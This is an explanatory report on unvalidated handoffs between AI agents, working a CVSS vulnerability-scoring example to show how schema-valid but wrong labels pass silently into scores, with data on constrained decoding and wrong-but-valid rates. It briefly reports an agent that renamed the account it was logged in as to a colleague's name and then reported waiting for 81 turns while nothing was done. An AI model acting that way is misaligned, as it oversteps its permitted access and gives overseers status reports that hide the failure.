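# Unvalidated handoffs between AI agents: how a valid but wrong classification passes unnoticed into a scoring model

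## What a handoff between agents is and what it promises

A handoff is the point at which one software component's output becomes another's input. In the pipelines that companies now build around large language models, the sender is often an AI agent, a program in which a language model reads input, decides on steps and produces output that other programs or people use. The receiver may be a second agent or just a formula. It often works from the sender's message alone, so it builds on any mistake the sender made about the case.

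Suppose a software company receives a few hundred reports a month about security flaws in its products. The reports are free text, such as an email from a researcher, a page of log output or steps for reproducing a crash. An agent reads each report and fills in a short form. One field holds the attack vector, meaning the position from which an attacker can reach the flaw, and its value must be network, adjacent, local or physical. Other fields record details such as whether the attacker needs an account. A fixed formula, usually a version of the public Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns the form into a severity score, which determines the report's place in the repair queue.

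The values on the form are labels. The program that assigns them is the classifying agent, and the formula is the scoring model. This scoring model is deterministic, meaning the same labels always give the same score.

### The message and its schema

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent of this kind as a language model combined with software scaffolding, such as tools, communication protocols and memory. They caution that verbs like "plan" and "reason" describe an agent's outputs and imply nothing about the underlying mechanism. An agent "plans" when the model produces outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them. This report uses "reads" and "decides" in the same way.

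*Maat* (Elina, 2026) models a whole workflow as a directed graph, with agents as the nodes and handoffs as the edges. Each handoff carries a structured payload and some data about the run and the state of the work. The vulnerability pipeline is about the smallest graph possible, with one sender, one receiver, and one edge that carries the form as its payload.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of such a message. Output is valid if it satisfies the schema, and correct if it matches the facts of the case under the definitions of the labels. A program needs only the message and the schema to test validity. To test correctness, it would also need the report, the definition of "local", and a way to compare the two, none of which the scoring model has.

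In a paper testing the author's own handoff checker, Elina demonstrates the gap with a small workflow that runs from customer intake to pricing to invoice. The pricing step passes on a well-formed message with a 40% discount, although the contract authorises only 10%. Without a check on the handoff, the next step accepts the arithmetic and issues the invoice. This staged example shows that such an error can happen, but not how often it does. The vulnerability case is harder in one respect, because "local" is the right answer for many other reports and so breaks no written limit, as the 40% discount does.

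### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to AI agents. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure is a violation of the service specification, which sets out what the system is supposed to deliver.

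Suppose a report describes a flaw that anyone on the internet can trigger, and the agent returns "local" instead of "network". This error is easy to locate in the field's value. If the formula then returns a different score than it would have for "network", that score is a further deviation, and so is any resulting change in the report's place in the queue.

The fault lies further back, and the message gives no clue to it. Wang and colleagues sort faults by kind, and at least four of their kinds could leave exactly this label behind:

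- *Specification.* The company's instructions told the agent to mark every flaw in a desktop program as local, including programs that accept network connections.
- *Integration.* The report contained the decisive sentence, and the agent misread or dropped it.
- *Fabrication.* The report was silent about access, and the agent asserted something that nobody had observed.
- *Decision.* The agent had adequate information and still made the wrong choice.

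Each of these needs a different repair. The word "candidate" in the definition also matters, because a finished run is seldom enough to establish what caused its outcome. Wang and colleagues mark every causal link in their records as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesised.

Whether a wrong label is also a failure depends on what the pipeline promises. If the promise is that every score matches the flaw in the report, the pipeline fails when it releases a wrong score. If the promise is only that engineers repair the most dangerous flaws first, a wrong score that leaves the order unchanged is an error but not a failure. If the promise is only that each report gets a number, wrong labels never make the pipeline fail. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as four items: the outcome that must hold at the end, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent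 may take, and the resources it may use. "Every label matches its report" belongs among the conditions, and a team that has never written it down will find it hard to say what a wrong score violates.

An error can also vanish before it does any harm, for instance when a person corrects the label before the formula runs.

Wang and colleagues examine a released run that shows a fault, an error and a failure in a less tidy setting. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The most important error was the agent's belief, carried from turn to turn, that Alex had received the question. The failure was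 that the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. For 81 turns the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply, which is a normal status to report.

### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if it produces an error message, a rejection or an alert, and silent if the run ends normally but the result is wrong. The table shows the difference using the same report, about the flaw that anyone on the internet can trigger, and changing only the attack vector field. It assumes that a program checks each message against the schema before the formula runs.

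| Attack vector field | Valid? | Correct? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing | no | no | The run stops, and the error message names the field |
| "remote" | no | close in meaning | The run stops: the value is not on the permitted list |
| "local" | yes | no | The formula returns a score, and the report joins the queue |
| "network" | yes | yes | The formula returns a score, and the report joins the queue |

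A security engineer would take the entry "remote" to mean roughly the same as "network", so it is much closer to the truth than "local". The schema check still rejects "remote" and accepts "local". From the outside, the runs with "local" and "network" look alike, because both end with a score and neither logs an error.

A loud failure tends to get fixed because work stops until someone fixes it, which may take a retry or an hour of somebody's time. A silent error is an incorrect output that triggers no message, rejection or alert, and the harm it does depends on what happens when someone or something acts on it. In this pipeline, a dangerous flaw might stay open for weeks while trivial ones are fixed first.

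How easy a failure is to notice depends partly on the software around the agent, and badly chosen software can hide it. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed agent runs. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a system in which one coordinating agent directs several specialists. In 26 of the 58, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then emitted a final answer that no agent had produced. A crash is normally among the easiest failures to notice, but these crashes looked like ordinary answers. The count comes from a plain text search, so it does not depend on the language model that did the paper's other annotation. Because the collection contains only failed runs, the count can't be used to estimate how often agents in general behave this way.

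One line of code could introduce the same defect into the vulnerability pipeline. If a programmer sets "local" as the default value to keep runs from stopping on a missing field, every missing label becomes "local", which is a valid value.

### Why anyone builds it this way

The division of labour is sensible. Language models can take in an email, a log file or a badly translated bug report and return something usable, which a formula cannot do. As Reid and colleagues put it, agents gain flexibility over traditional automation but often lose predictability and interpretability. A formula computes the same way every time, and anyone with the labels can recalculate the score.

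When the score is calculated from labels, an inspector can see that it rests on "local", open the report, and dispute that one field. If the model produced the score directly, two runs over the same report might give different numbers, and the inspector would struggle to tell which consideration had raised or lowered the score.

Some handoffs also exist because of how organisations grow. Reid and colleagues describe business units that automate their own work separately and then have to connect the results. An agent that processes new hires must coordinate with agents that set up computer access and payroll. A customer service department may run separate agents for triage, troubleshooting and escalation. The people who maintain the receiving agent may never have seen the sending agent's instructions.

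Let *ℓ* be the labels the agent returned, *ℓ\** the correct labels, and *f* the scoring formula. The company wants *f(ℓ\*)* but gets *f(ℓ)*. Because *f* is deterministic, it guarantees the same score for the same labels, but it doesn't check whether *ℓ* = *ℓ\**. If the labels differ, the two scores match only if *f* happens to give both sets the same number.

An auditor who recomputes the score from the stored labels confirms only the arithmetic. A wrong label gives the same wrong score every time, which can easily pass for reliability. The formula always gives the same score for the same labels, but that does not make the whole pipeline deterministic. If the agent processes one report twice and returns "local" the first time and "network" the second, the score may change even though the formula worked correctly both times.

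Elina warns that determinism is not correctness, since a wrongly configured rule can reproduce the same wrong verdict indefinitely. The paper's own first version had this problem. It reported that the product improved results in all six test workflows, based on scoring that used fixed rules and no language model. An audit after publication found that three of the scorers had credited any early halt as a prevented defect, even when the halt was a false alarm. Elina rescored the saved transcripts and withdrew the claim that results had improved in every workflow. The error was in the scoring rules rather than in a label, but the scorers' repeatability did not help reveal it either.

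### Where security guidance puts the problem

The best-known classification of such risks is the Top 10 for agentic applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) released the current version in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The eighth entry, ASI08, is Cascading Failures. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes it as false signals that pass through automated pipelines "with escalating impact".

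A wrong label is a false signal in an automated pipeline, so it fits the entry on cascading failures, if a little loosely. Much of the list concerns attackers, but a report can be misread without one. The preceding entry, ASI07, covers spoofed messages between agents, whereas the message containing the label "local" is genuine and unaltered. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the ten risks are lived experience, not theory, and they name a real incident for six of them, but not for cascading failures. A separate OWASP scoring document ranks "Agent Cascading Failures" third of ten, behind tool misuse and access control violations, but that order reflects experts' assessments of severity.

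Reid and colleagues describe a category closer to the vulnerability pipeline, cascading reliability failures, in which problems caused by the uneven competence of individual agents spread through a network and grow as they spread. Their report focuses on unreliable models and mostly sets deception aside, so these failures don't require an attacker.

Before AI agents, "cascading" had a narrower meaning. In Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, a cascading failure is one that grows over time through positive feedback. For example, one overloaded server fails, its load shifts to the others, and they fail too. The vulnerability pipeline as described has no such loop, so one wrong label gives one wrong score. A loop would appear if the company began feeding past labels back to the agent as worked examples, because one incorrect "local" label could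 then affect how the agent labels the next report of the same kind.

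## One wrong label followed through to the score

The formula in the vulnerability pipeline is public, so anyone can follow a wrong label through it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives the definitions, weights and equations. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is the US non-profit that owns CVSS. The current version of CVSS is 4.0, but the 3.1 formula is short enough to work by hand.

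Suppose a customer reports a flaw in the company's record-keeping web application. A read-only account is supposed to let its holder view every record but change none. The customer has found that the holder can overwrite any record by sending a crafted request over the internet. The request works every time, requires no action from any other user, and does no damage outside the application.

CVSS describes a flaw with eight labels, which it calls metrics. The last column gives the correct label for this report.

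| Metric | What it records | Permitted values and weights | Correct here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | where the attacker must be | network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 | network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | low 0.77, high 0.44 | low |
| Privileges required (PR) | what access the attacker needs beforehand | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (if scope is changed: low 0.68, high 0.5) | low |
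| User interaction (UI) | whether another person must take part | none 0.85, required 0.62 | none |
| Scope (S) | whether the damage crosses into something that a different security authority controls | unchanged, changed (no weight of its own) | unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | loss of secrecy | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | none |
| Integrity (I) | loss of trustworthy data | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | high |
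| Availability (A) | loss of access to the component | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | none |

A security authority is whatever enforces access rules, such as an application or an operating system.

The confidentiality label is easy to get wrong because FIRST counts only what the attacker gains through the flaw. The attacker ends up able to read and rewrite every record, which sounds like a breach of confidentiality. But the specification gives a nearly identical example, in which an attacker who already had read access gains write access and harms only integrity.

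CVSS combines the eight labels into one line of text called the vector string. For this report, the string starts with AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N and ends with /S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N. The letter N stands for "network" in the first field and for "none" everywhere else.

### The correct score

When scope is unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Impact         = 6.42 × ISS
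Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score     = Roundup( min(Impact + Exploitability, 10) )
```

ISS is short for impact sub-score. Roundup goes up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If impact is zero, the whole score is zero. With the correct labels, the numbers are:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 1)                       = 0.56
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.56                              = 3.5952
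Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85         = 2.8353
Base score     = Roundup(6.4305)                          = 6.5
```

FIRST sorts scores into five levels: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9), and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). Using the levels is optional. Suppose the company uses them, and its engineers drop other work for a High or Critical report but leave everything else for the next scheduled release. This flaw scores 6.5, which is Medium, so it waits for that release.

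### What a wrong label does to it

Each row below starts again from the correct vector and makes one mistake. The last row exchanges the values of two fields.

| Mistake | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium | the flaw waits, as it should |
| C:H for C:N | 5.18 | 2.84 | 8.1 | High | the decision changes |
| S:C for S:U | 3.99 | 3.11 | 7.7 | High | the decision changes |
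| AV:L for AV:N | 3.60 | 1.83 | 5.5 | Medium | only the number changes |
| C and I exchanged | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium | the score shows no trace |

The wrong confidentiality label raises ISS to 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.8064. Impact rises to 5.1771, the total is 8.0123, and the score is 8.1. Engineers drop other work for a flaw that could have waited. The reverse mistake is worse. If the agent returns C:N for a flaw that should be rated C:H, the score is 6.5 instead of 8.1, and the serious flaw waits for the next release.

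Scope has no weight of its own, but it determines which equations apply, so one wrong value affects the calculation in several places. When scope is set to changed, impact is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, which gives 3.9928. The weight for low privileges rises from 0.62 to 0.68, which raises exploitability to 3.1096. The formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 to get 7.6706, which rounds up to a score of 7.7.

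Labelling the flaw "local" instead of "network" lowers its score by one point but leaves it at Medium. Under the rule above, this changes nothing. If engineers instead work through the queue in strict order of score, the flaw falls behind every report that scores between 5.5 and 6.5. Both rules rely heavily on the base score, which measures severity and is "not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

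Swapping C and I is unusual because it leaves the score at the correct 6.5, so nobody who sees only the score could detect the error. The swapped labels describe an attacker who can read secret records but can't change anything. An engineer working from these labels would look for a data leak and might not notice that the write check is missing.

How much a given mistake changes the score also depends on the other seven labels. Suppose the flaw also let the attacker shut the application down, so that A:H was correct. The correct score would be 8.1, and the false C:H would raise it only to 8.8, which is still High. On a report of a harmless bug, with "none" correct for all three impact metrics, the same false C:H would raise the score from 0.0 to 6.5. ISS multiplies the remaining shares together, so each further "high" adds less than the one before. Exploitability is also a product, so a false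 "local" lowers the score more when the other conditions favour the attacker. For example, suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw at will, without an account or another person's help, with scope unchanged and "high" for all three impact metrics. A false "local" would then lower the score from 9.8 to 8.4.

Language models have made single-label departures of this kind on real vulnerabilities. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the assessments of three language models and compared the resulting vectors with those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the catalogue that NIST maintains. Of nine vulnerabilities, seven vectors matched and two differed in one metric:

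- For CVE-2017-3183 the models gave availability as "none" where the NVD has "high". The formula gives 8.1 instead of 8.8, and both are High.
- For CVE-2019-9042 they gave privileges required as "none" where the NVD has "high". The score goes from 7.2 to 9.8, or from High to Critical.

Nine cases are too few for an error rate, and the comparison assumes that the NVD is right.

The false C:H moves the score by 1.6 points, four times the formula's largest deviation in a 2022 study. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues had twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compare 66 common vectors by severity. They then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed fully with the experts' combined ranking. The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The study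 took the vectors as given, so it supports the formula's accuracy only when the labels are correct.

### Why the score does not reveal the labels

FIRST notes that several combinations of metric values may share a score. The eight metrics allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 combinations, but there are only 101 possible scores from 0.0 to 10.0, so at least one score must represent 26 or more combinations.

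The weights produce many of these coincidences. "Network", no privileges and no user interaction all weigh 0.85, while "adjacent", low privileges (with scope unchanged) and required interaction all weigh 0.62. Exploitability multiplies these weights, so the result is the same whichever of the three fields supplies the 0.62. Confidentiality, integrity and availability also share one set of weights, so it doesn't matter which of them is "high". Three possible fields for the 0.62 and three for the "high" give nine label combinations, all of which come to 6.4305 before rounding.

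Two wrong labels can therefore cancel out. If the agent returns "adjacent" with no privileges when the correct labels are "network" with low privileges, the score is still 6.5.

Rounding and the ceiling of 10 can also make different labels produce the same score. For a flaw with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H, the total before the ceiling is 10.73 with high availability impact, 10.65 with low and 10.42 with none. All three become 10.0, so any permitted value the agent puts in the availability field gives the same score.

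Mell and colleagues studied 66 vectors that cover 90% of the 73,446 NVD entries with a version 3.1 score in January 2021, and they give the number of entries for each vector. Under the formula, nine of the 66 vectors score 6.5. Eight of them belong to the family just described, and the ninth totals 6.4011, which rounds up to 6.5. Together the nine account for 4,993 entries. The vector in the worked example accounts for 407 of those, so someone who saw a 6.5 and guessed this vector would be right about 8% of the time. At least 9% of all the entries score between 5.5 and 6.5, so an entry that drops from 6.5 to 5.5 can fall behind all of them in a queue ordered by score.

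FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it, so the labels aren't lost. A company that stores the vector can always see that its 8.1 depends on C:H, but it can't tell from the vector whether C:H is correct. The mistaken agent's vector doesn't look unusual either, because 215 entries in the sample from Mell and colleagues have exactly the same one.

### The log of the 8.1 run

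Suppose each component writes a line when it finishes. With C:H in place of C:N, the log might read:

```
classifier  report 4127 processed, 8 of 8 fields filled
schema      exploitability fields AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N valid
schema      scope and impact fields S:U/C:H/I:H/A:N valid
scorer      impact 5.18, exploitability 2.84, base score 8.1
scorer      severity level High
queue       report 4127 added to High
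```

All six lines of the log are true. The agent filled eight fields, and H is a permitted value for confidentiality. The formula returns 8.1 for those labels, 8.1 is High, and the report went into the High queue. The error is in what H means here, that the attacker gains access to secret records. The log records only what each component did with its input and contains no claims about the application, so an inspector could check every line against the stored data without finding a discrepancy.

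To find the mistake, the inspector would have to open report 4127, see that the attacker's account could already view every record, and know the rule about counting only gains.

### Errors of assessment and errors of arithmetic

A wrong score can come from an error of assessment, in which a person or system assigns a wrong label, or from an error of arithmetic, in which the score does not follow from the labels, even if they are correct.

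Language models make both kinds of error when they produce the labels and the score together. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on reports that outside researchers had submitted for a reward. To tell the two kinds apart, they put each model's own vector through the official formula and compared the result with the model's stated score. A difference means the model miscalculated. In one case the vector held the most severe value in every field, which scores 10.0, but DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B each gave 9.8. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning relied on a value it attributed to an official calculator, while LLaMA's used a numerical weight for scope, which has none. The correct score for the same vector with scope unchanged is 9.8.

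Doing the calculation in code removes these errors if the code is correct. FIRST warns that on many systems, adding 0.1 and 0.2 in JavaScript gives 0.30000000000000004, which a naive Roundup function turns into 0.4. In the specification, it therefore suggests multiplying by 100,000 and converting to a whole number before rounding up. A programmer can test such code against known vectors once and then rely on it.

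The same code does not correct errors of assessment. One report in the study by Feng and colleagues described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and, its author added, plant login keys, for instance. The vendor and the researcher who found the flaw had agreed on C:N because it disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable rating chose C:H. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from overwriting files to running code, and then to exposed data. Recomputing the score from a vector that contains C:H gives the correct score for that vector, but it is still the wrong score for the flaw.

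A small case study in the same paper illustrates that better arithmetic doesn't ensure better labels. Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 four reports, a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, and it computed every score correctly. One report described an application that let users change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and it chose C:H/I:H, which scored 6.1. When the researchers gave it the same report in a form that separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the model chose C:L/I:L, which scored 4.2.

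The platform that published the report lists a score of 8.1, which counts the takeover, and the NVD lists 3.5. It is hard to say which is wrong. The formula can correctly produce 8.1, 6.1, 4.2 or 3.5, each from a different set of labels.

Human assessors also disagree about labels. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 09/05/2025* (2025) compares the labels of Talos, Cisco's security research group, with those of NIST's analysts. For CVE-2022-40732, Talos chose a local attack vector, low privileges and required user interaction. The NIST analyst chose a network attack vector, citing a lack of available information, and no required privileges or user interaction. The other five labels agree, including low attack complexity, so the two scores differ only through exploitability. This is 1.34 on the Talos labels and 3.89 on NIST's, a gap of about two and a half points. Code can compute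 either score correctly, but choosing between them requires more information about the flaw.

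## Why both components report success

In the log for the incorrect 8.1 score, the classifying agent reported eight filled fields and the scoring formula reported a number. Both lines were true, but to judge what they show, an inspector has to check what makes each component write its line.

The classifying agent reports success when the language model returns text that the software can parse as a form and the form satisfies the schema. The scoring model reports success when its formula has a weight for every label and the arithmetic produces a number. These conditions concern the message and the programs that handled it, not the flaw. If someone attached the finished form to a report about a different flaw in another product, both components would still report success.

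Once a form has passed the schema, the scoring model's success adds no evidence that the labels are right. The schema permits 2,592 combinations of labels, and the formula returns a score for every one of them. If one combination is right for a given report, the other 2,591 also pass both steps. With a looser schema that accepted any text as the attack vector, the formula's success would at least rule out an undefined label such as "remote", but not a permitted label that is wrong for the report, such as "local".

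### What a bare label leaves out

Suppose a researcher takes control of a background service by sending it malformed input from the same machine. The researcher doesn't report whether the service also accepts connections from the network. An agent might answer "probably local, but the service may listen on the network" in free text, but the form has room only for "local".

If the other labels match the earlier example, where a false "local" lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.4, this report gets 8.4. A report with the same labels whose author proved that the service accepts only local input would also get 8.4, so a reader can't tell the two apart by score.

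The doubt can disappear even if the agent never puts it into words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its text, and greedy decoding, a common setting, always picks the most probable one. The entry on the form is then the same whether the model gave "local" a probability of 51% or 99%. These probabilities aren't always a good guide to whether a label is right, but a receiver that gets only the label can't use them at all. Adding a comment field keeps "probably local" in the record, but the formula still uses only the eight labels.

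### How constrained decoding works

Instead of checking the form after the model has written it, a team can prevent the model from writing an invalid one. This technique is called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and the software intervenes at each step:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
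2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a form that satisfies the schema.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1, and chooses a token from among them.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) explains how two widely used tools restrict a model's output to a schema. Outlines turns the schema into a finite state machine, essentially a map of the moves allowed from each point in the text. XGrammar compiles the schema into a grammar and marks each token as allowed or forbidden. With either tool, the new probability of a permitted token is *P/Z*, where *P* is its original probability and *Z* is the sum of the original probabilities of all permitted tokens.

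This example uses the flaw that anyone on the internet can trigger, when the model has reached the attack vector field. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next word | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| remote | 0.50 | 0 |
| unclear | 0.20 | 0 |
| local | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| network | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| adjacent | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| physical | 0.01 | 0.03 |

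Without the mask, greedy decoding gives "remote", which fails the schema check and stops the run. The mask excludes "remote", so decoding gives "local" and the run continues. The software redistributes the 0.50 probability of "remote" among the permitted words in proportion to their existing probabilities. It doesn't give it all to "network", the nearest equivalent, because it checks tokens against the schema and doesn't compare their meanings.

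Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower the chance of the correct answer if the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same and the schema permits that answer. The example agrees with them. If the software draws a word at random according to the probabilities, the chance of "network" rises from 0.12 to 0.40. But the chance of a wrong permitted word rises by the same factor, from 0.18 to 0.60. Of the 0.70 that would have produced a loud failure, 0.28 now produces the correct label and 0.42 a silent error. (For answers of several tokens the split can shift, because *Z* depends on the path the text takes.)

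Masking can therefore turn a loud failure into either a correct answer or a silent error, depending on what the model writes instead. Nguyen and colleagues report both outcomes in tests with JSON, a common text format built from named fields. When Gemma2-9B answered school maths problems, a strict parser could read only 0.2% of its output. Masking raised this to 100%, and accuracy rose from zero to 86.7% when the mask also required the answer to be a whole number. Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of eight names. Masking the format raised its readable share from zero to 100% too, but its accuracy reached only 1.8%, so almost every loud failure had become a silent error.

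### Retries and repairs

Software can also deal with a malformed form afterwards, by asking the model again or editing the text. Suppose the software draws a word at random, as above, and repeats the request until the form is valid. If the attempts are independent, the final label is "network" with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.18), or 0.40, the same as with masking. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, points out that retries help with invalid JSON but don't fix valid answers that are wrong. A retry loop stops at the first valid form, whether or not its label is correct.

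Some edits are harmless, such as removing stray formatting marks from around a form, which leaves every label unchanged. Correcting a value's type can also be safe, though the evidence for this comes from constrained decoding. In Chavan's tests, small models wrote receipt prices as text, or with a dollar sign, where the schema required numbers. When masking forced them to write plain numbers, the values were correct.

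Replacing a label is different because it is a decision about the case. A synonym list that turns "remote" into "network" happens to be right for this flaw. A default value for unlisted entries, like the earlier one for missing fields, might turn "remote" into "local". The form passes either way, and the original entry, which would have stopped the run, is lost unless someone has arranged to log the replacement.

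### When no permitted label fits

"Unclear" had a probability of 0.20 in the example, and it may have been the most accurate answer if the report was vague. But the CVSS formula needs a value for each of its eight metrics, and none of them allows "unknown".

The schema also has no way to record that a message isn't about a vulnerability. If a customer writes to the same address to ask for a password reset, the agent's closest option is "none" for all three impact metrics. The score is then 0.0, the same as for a harmless bug. If the agent returns anything else, the password request enters the repair queue.

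Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*. The dataset they used, a public collection of spoken food orders called PIZZA, has no value for "not an order", and a model trained on it parses "hehe hehe" as a pizza order. After they added refusals to the training data, one of their two models refused 96% to 99% of unfamiliar non-orders. It also refused 2% to 5% of real orders, so allowing an answer such as "cannot determine" can make a model reject valid input.

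The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If the schema excludes that answer, masking reduces its chance to zero. They also tested a milder restriction, in which four small models had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but the software blocked those two words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "good" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the substitutes meant roughly the same thing. This is the "remote" and "network" problem in reverse, because the model's preferred word is off the list and an adequate one is on it.

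*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of data extraction from PDF files, distinguishes omission, where a model leaves out a value that exists, from hallucination, where it fills in an entry that should be empty. If a schema requires every field and allows no empty entries, validation rejects an omission but accepts a hallucinated value that fits the schema.

People who fill in the form face the same pressure. When the NIST analyst chose "network" for CVE-2022-40732 because information was lacking, the vector string got the same N as it would for a confirmed network attack.

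### How often valid values are wrong

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured validity and correctness separately for 21 models. Each test record contains a source text, a question, a schema and a reference answer. The source texts come from Wikipedia passages in 5,000 records, documents such as scans and dense tables in 209, and meeting transcripts in 115. The models received everything as text, so the results don't depend on how well a model can process images or audio. The schema was in the prompt, and the main test used no constrained decoding.

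Value accuracy is the share of reference values that the response matches exactly. A response that fails the schema scores zero. The table shows OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, alongside the best value accuracy of any model.

| Source | GPT-5.4 passes schema | GPT-5.4 value accuracy | Best value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 99.9% | 82.5% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) |
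| text from document images | 92.0% | 54.6% | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) |
| meeting transcripts | 86.9% | 18.0% | 23.7% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| all three, weighted | 99.3% | 79.8% | 80.4% (GLM-4.7) |

The last row is close to a pure text result, because the Wikipedia records carry 93% of the weight. Schema compliance was high for most other models too, with a median of 97.5% on text. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no schema could catch.

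Errors also add up across a record's fields. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% of the Wikipedia records completely right, even though a typical schema had only four top-level fields.

These figures overstate how often the models made errors that matter. Exact matching counts "United States" as an error where the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses its points. An extra or missing list item can reduce a text response's score to zero, because a separate rule gives no credit to responses whose structure differs too much from the reference. Singh and colleagues give examples of both real errors and harmless rewordings, but they don't count how many of each there were. They also estimate that about 3% of the text records themselves still contain errors.

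Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it because, they say, companies usually run extraction that way. A model that reasons through the source first might do better. Their own company's model, Interfaze-Beta, ranks sixth overall in the table. The newest models in the table include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

For the vulnerability pipeline, the existence of the gap matters more than its exact size. The benchmark can't supply an error rate for CVSS labels because the tasks differ. An attack vector field has only four permitted values, so harmless rewordings can't be counted as errors. But choosing between "local" and "network" often takes judgement, whereas most of the benchmark's records ask for facts stated in the source.

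### Counting wrong but valid outputs

The wrong-but-valid rate is the share of all outputs that satisfy the schema but are incorrect. Two of the 2026 studies measure it directly. Ray gave small models synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas, and compared JSON requested only in the prompt with JSON enforced by constrained decoding. A separate test used 200 requests for calendar entries. Ahmed and colleagues trained two models on pizza orders, using several notations for the same order, and tested them on 1,357 orders written by people.

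| Test | Output | Correct and usable | Wrong but valid | Invalid or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters | requested JSON | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| same | enforced JSON | 11.0% | 88.9% | about 0% |
| Ray, Qwen2.5-3B | requested JSON | 39.0% | 43.6% | 17.4% |
| same | enforced JSON | 23.7% | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Ray, calendar, Qwen2.5-1.5B | requested JSON | 91.5% | 8.5% | 0% |
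| same | enforced JSON | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B | JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 3.5% |
| same | plain words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, LFM2.5-350M | JSON | 70.7% | 19.1% | 10.2% |
| same | plain words | 77.4% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The top two rows show that enforcing the schema eliminated the invalid outputs, more than a third of the total, but barely changed the share of correct, usable answers. Nearly all the failures that had been detectable as invalid outputs became valid but wrong answers, which raised no error. A dashboard that tracked only valid output would have shown an improvement from 61.5% to 100%.

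The calendar test had no invalid outputs to convert, and the rate of valid but wrong outputs still rose sixfold. Of the 104 failures with enforced JSON, 102 had a wrong duration and no other mistake. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry of 180 minutes, with the right date, time, person and topic.

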